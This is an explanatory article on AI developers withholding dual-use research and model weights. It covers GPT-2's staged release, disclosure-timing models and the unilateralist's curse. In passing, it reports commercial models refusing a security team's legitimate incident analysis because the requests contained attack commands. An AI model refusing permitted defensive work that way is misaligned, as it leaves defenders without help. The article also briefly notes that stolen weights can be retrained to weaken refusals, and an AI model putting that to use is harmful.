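# Voluntary restraint on publishing dual-use AI research results and model details

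## What do AI developers hold back, and in what ways?

Publication restraint means withholding, delaying or shortening a publication to reduce harm. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) apply it to dual-use results and model details. A dual-use result is a finding that can be used both for legitimate purposes and to cause serious harm, such as a protein design technique that could yield a medicine or a poison. Model details are what someone would need to rebuild or assess a model: its weights, architecture, training data, training methods, compute and code. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it.

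The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* traces how AI developers have withheld models from 2019, when OpenAI held back its text generator GPT-2, to April 2026, when its competitor Anthropic decided to keep Claude Mythos Preview from the public. By then such decisions were common enough for the magazine TIME to cover them in *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026), an article listed by the Georgetown research centre CSET. In September, Google also kept its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public "for now", according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

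AI developers sometimes withhold knowledge as well as products. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies told the US government but did not publish their methods, or even the exact dates of discovery.

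### The habit of open publication

Such restraint departs from normal practice in machine learning. Researchers post preprints (manuscripts put online before peer review), share their code, and present at conferences, often without waiting for a journal. In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) point to the backlash against *Nature Machine Intelligence* over the journal's paywall, and to leading conferences that were moving to open review and demanding code and datasets. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) contrasts staged release with the norm of publishing everything at once.

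Researchers have good reasons to publish openly. Openness spreads the benefits of research and lets other researchers criticise a result and build on it, according to *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019), a companion paper on faked audio, video and text. In Axios' *Computer science's public safety question*, Brent Hecht, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, called the belief that "openness is a fundamental good" a core principle of his discipline while explaining why he had begun to doubt it.

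AI researchers never published everything, though. Whittlestone and Ovadya concede that few laboratories always published a system that others could run, and that many left out the models, data or code needed for straightforward replication. According to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), when AI researchers withheld results at that time, they usually did so to protect intellectual property. Developers who now cite safety as a reason to withhold their work are therefore departing from a norm of openness that the field already made exceptions to for convenience and money.

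Some researchers wanted prepublication review, in which someone other than the authors judges whether a manuscript could aid harm. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) surveyed machine-learning researchers about the practice, using looser wording that covered any serious discussion of the ethics of publishing. Respondents who knew more about AI safety were more likely to support prepublication review. By then, one conference had rejected four papers on ethical grounds.

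### What each item gives an outsider

A disclosure helps an attacker more when it leaves them less work to do. Ovadya and Whittlestone sort the dangers roughly on that basis. A product hazard is software that someone can use for harm as it stands, so it helps people with little skill or only a passing wish to do damage. A data hazard is detailed information, such as code or a blueprint, which helps people who have some technical ability but no first-rate researchers. An attention hazard is just the idea that something can be done.

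A model's weights are close to a finished product. Someone who stole the weights of Gemini 4 Argon and had enough suitable hardware could run the model immediately, without Google's monitoring, and train it further to weaken its refusals. Google could not shut that copy off. Developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, deliberately accept this loss of control.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) names one training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its further training. Even a reader who knew every detail of the method would still need the computing power, data and engineers to make it work. Knowing the method is therefore almost no help to a small criminal group, but it can be very valuable to a rival company. Google openly published the Transformer, a network architecture, and OpenAI built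 its GPT models on it. Mora's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* describes this history alongside Google's later decision to delay papers it considers strategic.

Delaying publication of a software flaw's details by a few weeks can matter a lot. The flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found include a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD, according to *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026). The details of such a bug give an attacker a starting point against every machine that still has it, but they lose most of their value once the maintainers have written a fix and users have installed it.

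A toxin design takes more steps to turn into harm. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes computer studies in which AI design tools produced altered versions of dangerous proteins, such as ricin, that evaded the screening DNA-synthesis companies run on orders. An outsider with the full data would have candidate sequences and, perhaps more useful, a way to get an order past the screening. They would still have to make the protein, and because the studies were done on computers, they don't establish how many of the designs would be poisonous.

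A technique can remain hard for most people to use for years after researchers develop it. Face2Face, which alters a person's expressions in live video, was three years old when Ovadya and Whittlestone wrote, and nobody had turned it into a product that ordinary people could easily use. They thought this made harmful use vastly less likely. Synthetic photographs of faces, by contrast, did become easy to get. Researchers had been able to make fairly good ones for more than a year when websites began producing them for anyone who clicked, including people who wanted pictures for fake accounts.

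Even without a tool or recipe, the news that something is possible helps a capable rival decide where to spend effort. The US National Security Agency (NSA) issued a public warning about the December findings without naming the affected algorithm, but Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* already included experts' remarks about 256-bit elliptic-curve cryptography, a common way of protecting internet traffic. Nobody in a position to know confirmed that guess. When Anthropic and OpenAI told the public that the findings do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, they also let attackers know that they could skip the mathematics behind those standards.

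Even a paper's title can reveal details of unpublished research. A few days earlier, before Anthropic published a separate set of cryptographic papers, the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi had posted a hash of one paper's title. A hash is a short string computed from a text. It does not reveal the text, but anyone can use it to check a guess. According to The Block's *Cryptographer says forthcoming Anthropic result does not appear to affect Bitcoin* (2026), a security researcher posted a candidate title whose hash matched, and the title named both the type of algorithm and the mathematical structures it worked on.

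Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security told Axios he saw a reason to suppress a harmful finding when it is hard to discover and easy to reproduce. Publication saves others the difference in effort between discovering a finding and reproducing it. That difference is large for a software bug and small for a training method that only a handful of companies could afford to use.

### The forms of restraint

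Developers can choose from a range of options between publishing and staying silent. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) places approaches to disclosure on a spectrum between the two, and Ovadya and Whittlestone divide the decision into what to release, when, and to whom. They also coined the term "access ratchet" for the fact that wider access is easy to grant but very hard to take back, which is the most important consideration when a developer is unsure.

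| Form | What the developer does | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Full withholding | Publishes nothing, perhaps not even the fact of a discovery | Yes, by publishing later, though theft or independent rediscovery may end the secrecy first |
| Delay | Publishes on a later date or after some event, such as a fix | Yes, until publication; never afterwards |
| Redaction | Publishes the finding but leaves out code, data or steps | Can add the missing parts later; cannot withdraw what is already in print |
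| Staged release | Publishes in steps, with time between them to watch for misuse | Can stop before the next step; cannot recall copies from earlier ones |
| Restricted access | Gives a model or data only to vetted users | Mostly, if the model runs on the developer's own servers; not once users hold the files |
| Private disclosure to those affected | Tells the people who can fix a weakness, before or instead of the public | No, since the recipients cannot unlearn it; can still choose whether to tell the public |

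A developer that delays publication can set a date in advance, reassess the risk at intervals (Ovadya and Whittlestone suggest every two months as an example), or wait for an outside event, such as another group publishing the same technique. In coordinated disclosure, computer-security researchers first privately tell those who can fix a weakness, then tell the public on an agreed date.

Full withholding, which looks like the safest option in the table, works only if the findings stay secret. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* raises the possibility that thieves could steal code-breaking algorithms from the AI companies that discovered them. Anthropic and OpenAI reported restricting access to the findings and tightening security around their most capable models, evidently with this risk in mind.

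In practice developers combine these forms of restraint. The toxin researchers worked confidentially with outside partners for ten months on patches for the screening software, and Microsoft delayed public disclosure until the patches were in wide use. The researchers also redacted their manuscript. The journal *Science* rejected the first version because its description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work, as The Tech (2025) reported. It accepted the paper only with restricted access to the sensitive data, under which a nonprofit vets each person who asks for it. Redaction alone had failed because removing details that a criminal could copy may also leave referees unable to check the work.

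*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a four-level "disclosure ladder" as a standard for partial disclosure. At the second level, researchers share weights, prompts or test records with vetted replicators. At the third, they state publicly that they are withholding material and why, then release it once the risk has fallen or defences exist. The ladder is meant to let others test the evidence for a claim without acquiring the capability behind it.

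### Publishing a result and releasing a product

A developer can publish what a model found and keep the model. In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks on cryptographic schemes, one of them on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES, and Green (2026), in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results*, noted that both were outputs of a model still unreleased. Mathematics offers more examples. An unreleased version of Claude produced a proposed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped with proofs for hundreds of problems, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*. (Academics were still reviewing the Riemann proof at the end of November.)

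Developers release a model while withholding its technical details as often as they do the reverse. OpenAI released GPT-4 as a product in 2023, but its *GPT-4 Technical Report* left out the model's size and architecture, the hardware, the training compute, the construction of the dataset and the training method. Customers could use the model but not rebuild it, an arrangement that also works very well for selling software. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* had suggested this arrangement in 2018, calling it central access licensing, as a possible way to spread a capability widely while limiting its abuse.

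A report that a company "released" a dangerous capability could mean that it published a paper, opened a paid service or put weights up for download, and only the last of these gives others the model itself.

### Three motives for the same silence

A developer may withhold research results or model details to prevent harm, protect a commercial lead, or avoid embarrassment or a lawsuit. Outsiders cannot tell the reason from the omission alone.

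Developers sometimes cite both commercial and safety reasons for withholding details. OpenAI justified the omissions in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* by "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models but did not indicate which reason applied to which item, so readers cannot tell why a given detail was withheld. The figure for training compute is more obviously useful to a competitor than to a terrorist. Omitting a description of the dataset could also have reduced the company's legal risk, since a list of training sources is useful evidence for a copyright holder who wants to sue. OpenAI did not give this reason, and nothing in the report shows that it played a part.

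Google DeepMind's reported limits on publishing have little to do with safety. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the laboratory had introduced stricter internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, recalls that the new rules made it harder to publish work that revealed commercially valuable techniques or could expose weaknesses in products. Restricting work on the techniques looks like ordinary trade secrecy, but restricting work on the weaknesses is more worrying because users have an interest in knowing about them. DeepMind replied at the time that it remained committed to publishing research.

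The Montreal AI Ethics Institute warned in its *Report prepared by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (MAIEI) on Publication Norms* (2020) that if researchers find a risk in a model, people with a stake in it could use responsible release as a loophole to bury the finding. Withholding a model can also advertise it, since calling it too dangerous to sell suggests that it is very capable. Fortune (2026) reported that some analysts dismissed the limited releases of spring 2026 as marketing.

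Outsiders can seldom settle such disputes because they would have to see the withheld method to judge whether it would help an attacker. Safety and commercial motives also often coincide. Keeping a training recipe secret keeps it from both criminals and competitors, so the developer profits whatever its motive.

Two clues can still help show whether a developer is trying to prevent harm or protect its lead. The first is how much revenue it gives up. Holding back a finished product means losing sales, which is at least some evidence of sincerity, whereas holding back a training method loses little revenue and may protect a good deal of it. The second is what determines when the developer publishes. Microsoft tied publication of the toxin work to the adoption of patches, so the delay lasted as long as defenders needed it. The DeepMind embargo, as reported, ran for six months whether or not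 anyone had anything to fix, which fits protecting a lead much better than preventing harm. Neither clue is proof. A company can sincerely fear misuse of a result that can never be patched, in which case its silence has no natural end date.

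## When does withholding a result reduce harm?

Withholding a result keeps it from attackers, but also from people who would use it to build defences, so it reduces harm only if the attackers lose more. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, both then at Oxford, set out what determines which side loses more. They deliberately leave out the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth, so a result can still be worth publishing even if withholding it would reduce harm.

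### What each side gains from a publication

Attackers gain little from a publication if they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or learned it from one another anyway. They also gain little if they don't follow research, or if they lack the money and skills to apply it. Publication therefore most helps attackers who can apply a result but wouldn't otherwise have it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range the "Goldilocks zone".

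Who gains from publication depends on what the developer releases. Code lets less capable groups use a result, much as the hazards Ovadya and Whittlestone describe suggest. A new idea is most useful to very capable groups that had narrowly missed it, and weights are most useful to people who can't afford to train the model.

Defenders, like attackers, benefit from a published result only if it gives them something new that they can use. But defenders have more left to do once they understand the problem. Somebody has to look for a fix, a fix has to be possible, and it has to reach everyone who is exposed.

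The case for publishing software flaws is usually strong. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so withholding it protects users less. The case is weaker for locks, because they are much harder to fix. In 2003 the computer-security researcher Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy he knew of was to replace the master-key system, which owners would have had to do by hand, building by building. The case is weaker still in nuclear engineering, because a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge helps a country make a bomb but doesn't help anyone defend against one.

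### Why the norms of software security may not fit AI

Coordinated disclosure is normal in computer security, and in 2019 several AI researchers used that field's arguments for openness to defend releasing text generators. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, argued that researchers needed access to these tools to guard against their malicious use.

Shevlane and Dafoe reply that AI misuse often exploits social habits, which nobody can patch. Criminals had recently used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising one another by voice. People have good reasons to keep that habit.

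Automatic detection offers only partial protection against fakes. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a generator of fake news articles, partly to help people develop detectors. When they filtered Grover's articles through a detector, those that got past it were harder to catch unless the detector could also train on many of them. A forger with a copy of the detector can do the same filtering. Screening telephone calls for fake voices might also mean monitoring everyone's calls, which many people would consider worse than the fraud.

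Some defenders also need the publication less than attackers do. Facebook, for example, employed many AI researchers and was better able than most attackers to reach a relevant insight on its own. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

This argument holds up well for fake voices and text, but less well for AI research as a whole. Although Claude Mythos Preview found the old OpenBSD bug, it is an ordinary software flaw, and the usual software norms suit it. A weakness in widely used cryptography is closer to the master-key problem, because even if a replacement exists, people have to install it in many systems. The altered toxins are an awkward case for any rule based on the field of research. Biology is one of Shevlane and Dafoe's examples of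 a field where defences can be scarce, yet Microsoft's researchers and their partners could improve the screening with a software patch. A developer therefore has to ask who could close each weakness and how quickly.

Shevlane and Dafoe recommend judging the family of methods that a paper will lead to, because looking only at the paper itself can also mislead. An appendix to *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* cites the objection that GPT-2 was useless for automated disinformation because its text was hard to direct. Later models, including Grover, had already begun to remove that limitation.

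They also assumed that scientific discoveries are harder to repeat than software bugs are to find. That assumption is less safe now that several companies have models capable of research. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found the weaknesses they disclosed in December, and there were near-simultaneous attacks on HAWK, a digital-signature scheme. Another leading developer could plausibly rediscover a withheld result independently, although a criminal group without such a model may still be years from doing so.

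Shevlane and Dafoe reject the excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" That is a sensible way to write a norm, since otherwise every laboratory could justify publishing by pointing to the others. But a developer can't use it to estimate how much time its own silence will gain if its rivals ignore the norm.

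### How much does release add?

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a developer deciding whether to release a dual-use AI model's weights, and it accounts for what rivals release. If the developer withholds the weights, other people can still look for a substitute, meaning any other route to an adequate version of the same capability. They might steal the weights, build their own model, buy access through an intermediary or wait for a competitor's release. The same reasoning applies roughly to a withheld research result, which others might also rediscover independently.

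Sophisticated attackers obtain a substitute at rate λS, and defenders at rate λD. Commey assumes each rate is constant, so a group's chance of succeeding next month does not depend on how long it has already searched. The probability that a group still has no substitute after t years is exp(−λt), and its average wait is 1/λ years. The baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years.

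Commey made these numbers up for illustration, but attackers may be faster, because a state agency can steal a model or evade a supplier's restrictions and a small hospital can't. Even a paying customer may be unable to use a restricted model for defence. When the AI platform Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 intrusion into its systems, commercial models refused requests that contained real attack commands. Its team finished the analysis by running its own copy of GLM 5.2, an open-weight model.

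Release gives the capability to everyone at once, but it adds nothing for a group that would have had a substitute by then. The expected gain at time t is therefore the usefulness of the capability to that group, q, multiplied by the chance that it would still have been without one:

**gain from release = q · exp(−λt)**

Suppose the capability is equally useful to both sides (q = 1). After one year, the gain from release is exp(−0.95), or about 0.39, for sophisticated attackers and exp(−0.70), or about 0.50, for defenders. Defenders gain more because they would be more likely to still lack the capability without release. After two years, the gains fall to 0.15 and 0.25, because both groups would probably have found another route by then.

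The result is sensitive to q. Commey's full baseline makes the capability slightly more useful to attackers (1.10) than to defenders (0.95), which brings the one-year gains closer together, at 0.43 for attackers and 0.47 for defenders. Over any period shorter than about seven months, attackers gain more under the same assumptions. Developers who agree on every input could therefore reasonably make different choices, withholding a model if they care about the next three months or releasing it if they care about the next two years.

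Different rates can also reverse the answer. If attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5, release adds about 0.82 to attackers after a year and only 0.22 to defenders. These rates might apply to a weakness in a large online platform whose own engineers would soon have found it.

According to Commey, the UK government's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months in its 2025 tests. An attacker who waited for an equivalent open-weight model would thus wait less than the 1.05 years in Commey's baseline. But Commey is right not to put the institute's figure straight into the formula, because a model with similar test scores may not be an adequate substitute for a particular attack, and the evidence on longer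 tasks came from only a handful of simulated networks.

### The chance of a defender head start

A developer can also give defenders a result early and publish it later. This gives defenders a head start only if they put a protection in place before the public release and before attackers get a substitute for the result.

Let μ be the rate at which defenders deploy a protection, and τ the length of the private window in years. The chance that a defender finishes at about time s is proportional to μ·exp(−μs). The chance that attackers still have no substitute at that moment is exp(−λS·s). If the two are independent, we can multiply them and add up the products over every moment from the start of the window to its end, which gives:

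**chance of a head start = μ/(μ + λS) · (1 − exp(−(μ + λS)τ))**

The fraction at the front is the chance that the defender beats the attackers with no deadline. The part in brackets is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes.

If μ is 2 a year, so that defenders need six months on average, and λS stays at 0.95, the fraction in front of the bracket is 2/2.95, or 0.68. For a six-month window, the bracket is 1 − exp(−1.475), or 0.77. The product is about 0.52, so withholding the result for six months works only slightly more than half the time.

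| Defenders' average time to deploy | Two-week window | Three months | Six months | One year | No deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months (μ = 2) | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| One year (μ = 1) | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Two years (μ = 0.5) | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.34 |

Halving the notice period from six months to three lowers defenders' chance of a head start from 0.52 to 0.35. Defenders who take two years on average have only a 0.18 chance with six months' notice, and extending the period cannot raise it above 0.34, because attackers will usually be ready first. The chance is lower still when attackers are fast. In Commey's example with λS = 4 and μ = 0.5, a year's notice gives defenders a head start only 11% of the time.

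Defenders often work to the deadline, so a longer window can slow them down. The formula treats their speed as fixed, so a longer window always looks at least as good. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a public body that decides how long to keep a software flaw secret and a vendor that decides when to issue the patch. In the model, the vendor typically takes longer than is best for society, so the public body does better to shorten the secret period and get the patch sooner. Giving the vendor longer doesn't always produce a better patch either.

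In the table, a one-year window succeeds 44% of the time if defenders take a year on average. If a six-month deadline made them work twice as fast, the chance would rise to 52%. That gain depends on whether defenders can speed up. A vendor can assign more programmers to a patch, but a hospital replacing old equipment may not be able to go faster.

Arora and colleagues also considered users who can protect themselves with a workaround before the patch arrives. Workarounds strengthen the case for early disclosure, but they can raise the total cost to society, because users who have them leave those who don't worse off.

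Publishing a fix can reveal the flaw to attackers, who may then target people who haven't installed it. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models this as a game between a hacker, software vendors and their users, some of whom find the update more trouble than it is worth. In this model, disclosure can be the best policy only when the hacker could search for an unknown flaw with little effort. This agrees with Shevlane and Dafoe's point about what attackers would have learned anyway, since a hacker who would probably have found the flaw learns little from the update.

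### Low-skilled attackers and releases that nobody can undo

Neither calculation is enough to decide whether to publish. Comparing 0.39 with 0.50 accounts for sophisticated attackers and defenders, but not for people who would never obtain a substitute on their own. For those people λ is close to zero, so release adds almost the full value of q, however long the period is.

The gain to low-skilled attackers can easily outweigh the defenders' advantage. With q = 1 for everyone, defenders gain about 0.11 more than sophisticated attackers after a year, while low-skilled attackers gain about 1. If sophisticated attackers do as much harm with a unit of capability as defenders prevent with it, release does more harm than good when low-skilled attackers do more than about 11% as much harm with that unit.

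That can be reconciled with the Goldilocks zone, in which people with little skill gain nothing from a publication, if q varies with what is published. A paper on the mathematics of a cipher has a q of nearly zero for someone who can't understand it, while a ready-made attack tool has a high q. Model weights can be anywhere in between. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, published the weights of its very large Kimi K3 in July 2026 and recommends running it on at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips). That rules out most petty criminals unless someone else hosts the model for them.

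Because nobody can recall published weights (the access ratchet), Commey counts a one-time penalty against open release for any lasting harm. This penalty should be small for a software bug that nearly everyone will patch, and much larger for weights that remain useful to criminals for years.

Commey then combines these effects to compare four policies: keeping the model under controlled access, giving it to selected defenders before release, releasing the weights with safeguards, and releasing them with minimal restrictions. Skilled users can remove the safeguards from downloaded weights, but the safeguards may still deter casual users. Each policy is best under some of the assumptions tested. Under the baseline assumptions, giving defenders private access for 1.72 years before release does best, narrowly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. Commey warns against taking that length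 as a recommendation, partly because the calculation allowed no window longer than two years.

Across 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, release with safeguards was best in 43.6% of cases, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose for the inputs, so they aren't probabilities. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of cases with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones.

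How often controlled access came out best depended more on low-skilled misuse than on how quickly attackers found substitutes. Controlled access came out best in 2.5% of cases in the lowest quarter of the range for low-skilled misuse and 38.2% in the highest. That share fell from 25.3% at the slow end of the range for finding substitutes to 12.9% at the fast end. People who argue that "the bad guys will get it anyway" are usually arguing about substitutes, the less important of the two inputs. Nobody has measured how much harm low-skilled attackers would do with a public release, and Commey lists this among six unmeasured quantities that the model needs.

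The model also oversimplifies by treating access as all or nothing and by assuming that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. A rival's open release would break the second assumption because it would reach both groups on the same day. The head-start formula leaves out fixes that don't work and recipients who leak, so 0.52 is probably optimistic. I would use the model to identify what a developer needs to find out, but not to choose the developer's policy.

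### When several developers hold the same result

When several developers hold the same result, any one of them can publish it, so the one most optimistic about publishing decides for all. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, they derive it for people who all want the common good and disagree only about what would serve it.

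Suppose that publishing a result would do harm, with a true value of −1. Each laboratory estimates that value with a normally distributed error centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 1. A laboratory publishes if its estimate is above zero, which happens about 16% of the time, so a single laboratory would withhold the result 84% of the time. The chance that four independent laboratories all withhold it is 0.84⁴, or about 50%. With ten laboratories, at least one publishes 82% of the time, even though none of them is biased or reckless.

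Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone. They could pool their evidence, take a majority vote or let one member decide. Without communicating, each could also require a higher estimated value before publishing. Under the assumptions in the paper, four laboratories do best if each publishes only when it estimates the value at more than 1. In the example above, this cuts the chance of a harmful publication from about 50% to 9%. If the true value were instead +1, making publication beneficial, at least one of the four would still publish 94% of the time.

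*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people are wrong to see the curse as a flaw in everyone who can act alone, because those who understand their own fallibility will already be more cautious. That is fair, and the higher bar is that kind of caution. But it only helps if laboratories apply it, and a company with a product to promote has a reason not to.

*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* raises a more basic objection, that acting alone has often turned out well. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not favour their principle. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. They reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons. The Ellsberg case also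 seems a poor guide to whether to publish a working method of attack, since voters needed to know what he leaked but have no comparable use for an exploit.

Requiring several reviewers to approve a publication unanimously creates the opposite problem to the unilateralist's curse: the most pessimistic reviewer decides, and useful work stays secret too often. The strength of the curse also depends on how independent the errors are. Laboratories that hire from the same universities and read the same papers will tend to make the same mistakes, so the curse among four of them may be closer to what two independent laboratories would face.

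To set the right threshold for publishing a result, a developer needs at least a rough idea of how many others have it. Developers that keep their discoveries secret from one another lack this information, and a laboratory that asks the others reveals that it has found something.

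## How do AI developers decide what to withhold?

When OpenAI was deciding in February 2019 whether to release its language model GPT-2, it had to guess how soon others would catch up. GPT-2 continues any text a user gives it, and was trained to predict the next word on text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) acknowledged that some researchers could already reproduce the work. OpenAI still withheld the full model, hoping that fewer groups would publish a copy at first and that the field would use the time to discuss what such systems might do.

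### GPT-2, from refusal to release

OpenAI withheld the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code. It published a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text with it. It worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, or mass-produce spam, phishing messages and abusive posts. These were predictions about a model whose output was still erratic. In OpenAI's own tests, about half the samples on familiar subjects such as Brexit were reasonable, but the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

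OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment, admitted that it might be wrong, and promised to discuss it again in six months, but did not promise to release the model. It switched to a staged release only in May, according to MIT Technology Review, so staged release began as a revision of an outright refusal.

| Month in 2019 | Size of model released | What OpenAI did alongside |
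|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Published the paper; withheld the larger models, dataset and training code |
| May | 355 million | Shared the two larger models with research partners; published sample texts from all four sizes |
| August | 774 million | Reported early findings; published a standard agreement for sharing models between organisations |
| November | 1.5 billion | Published the full weights and a program for detecting GPT-2's text |

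(Parameters are the same learned numbers as weights. OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

For the May release, OpenAI listed the factors it had weighed: how easily different users could get coherent text from each model size, how much of the work people still had to do, how soon others would replicate and publish the model, signs of real-world use, demonstrations of possible misuse, demand for good uses, and advice from experts and other interested parties. It gave no thresholds, so another laboratory could weigh the same factors and reach a different decision. It explained replication most clearly. OpenAI thought many groups could already train a model like the 355-million-parameter one, in which case withholding it would achieve little.

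### What OpenAI learned between the stages

Four institutions studied the models while OpenAI held back the largest one. Cornell University looked at whether readers believed the text, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies at possible use by extremists, the University of Oregon at bias, and the University of Texas at Austin at detection.

In August, OpenAI reported that 72% of readers in one Cornell group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked some of the better samples to show them, much as a propagandist would, so the figure is a poor measure of the model alone. OpenAI said such results made it more cautious about releasing language models.

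By November, Cornell researchers had compared the credibility of text from different model sizes. People gave the 355-million-parameter model a score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The last increase was only 0.19, which made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model. This reasoning was sensible up to a point, because the 774-million-parameter model was already public and OpenAI could withhold only the remaining improvement. But a developer who considers only the next release can overlook how much the increases add up to, which in this case was 0.84 from the 355-million-parameter model to the full one.

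The Middlebury researchers trained GPT-2 further on texts from four ideologies (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) and got it to produce propaganda for each. They showed that an extremist group could do this, but not that one had, or that the propaganda would win more recruits than the group's existing pamphlets.

OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company had estimated in August that a working system would need accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%. This gap matters because people write most text. Suppose that a machine wrote 10,000 of a million articles, and that a detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It catches 9,500 of the machine's articles but also flags 49,500 that people wrote, so about five in six of the flagged articles are false positives. At 99.9% accuracy, that share falls to about one in eleven. OpenAI published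 its detector anyway, to help research, and acknowledged that this would also help adversaries evade detection.

OpenAI reported in November that it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found people discussing the use of GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. This is weak evidence that the model was harmless, because the second-largest version had been public for only about three months. OpenAI also acknowledged that nobody could reliably recognise the model's text and that it could not know of every threat. The finding also does not show that the staged release prevented anything. If nobody wanted to misuse the model, OpenAI would have found the same lack of misuse after publishing it all in February.

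### Students catch up

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, trained a model the size of the full GPT-2 within a few months of GPT-2's announcement. He had never used this type of network before. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) estimated that he worked about 200 hours, most of them in April and May, and spent €600 to €800 of his own money. Google lent him specialised chips for free through a research programme. He had to guess several training details, so his model was not necessarily as good as GPT-2, despite being the same size.

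Leahy announced that he would release the weights on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to, but then changed his mind. In August, OpenAI said that nobody had yet publicly released a model of that size, although it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Hugging Face also decided not to release the large GPT-2, and the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington at first withheld the large versions of Grover.

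This restraint ended when a single group, a team at Brown University, published its own 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 after the August release. According to *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, two master's students with no background in language modelling did much of the work. The team adapted Grover's code and used OpenAI's description to rebuild the training data, which came from web pages linked in upvoted Reddit posts. Their model scored about as well as OpenAI's on most of the datasets they tried. Google again supplied the computing, which the team valued at about $50,000.

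The Brown group argued that so many others could do the same that withholding the model protected nobody, and that large language models were the best tool for catching machine-written text. They also said they had tried several times, without success, to reach GPT-2's authors about details of the model and its evaluation. If that is right, OpenAI missed an easy chance to talk to people who were about to undo its policy. Leahy's change of mind suggests that such a conversation might have been worthwhile.

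Withholding the full weights gained between six and nine months, about what the unilateralist's curse would predict when half a dozen groups have the same thing and most of them prefer to wait. That may still have been long enough for the discussion it was meant to allow. The plan was clearly weak for anyone who needed more time, because OpenAI had published the method and withheld only the weights, which a reader could reproduce by following it. In 2023, people were still downloading the imitation dataset close to 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

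Staged release can fail quickly. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022 before publishing the model's weights. Someone leaked the weights 12 days after the service opened, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### Was GPT-2 dangerous enough to withhold?

Most academic language researchers disliked OpenAI's decision. According to *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), written a day after the announcement, they thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had withheld it to get into the news.

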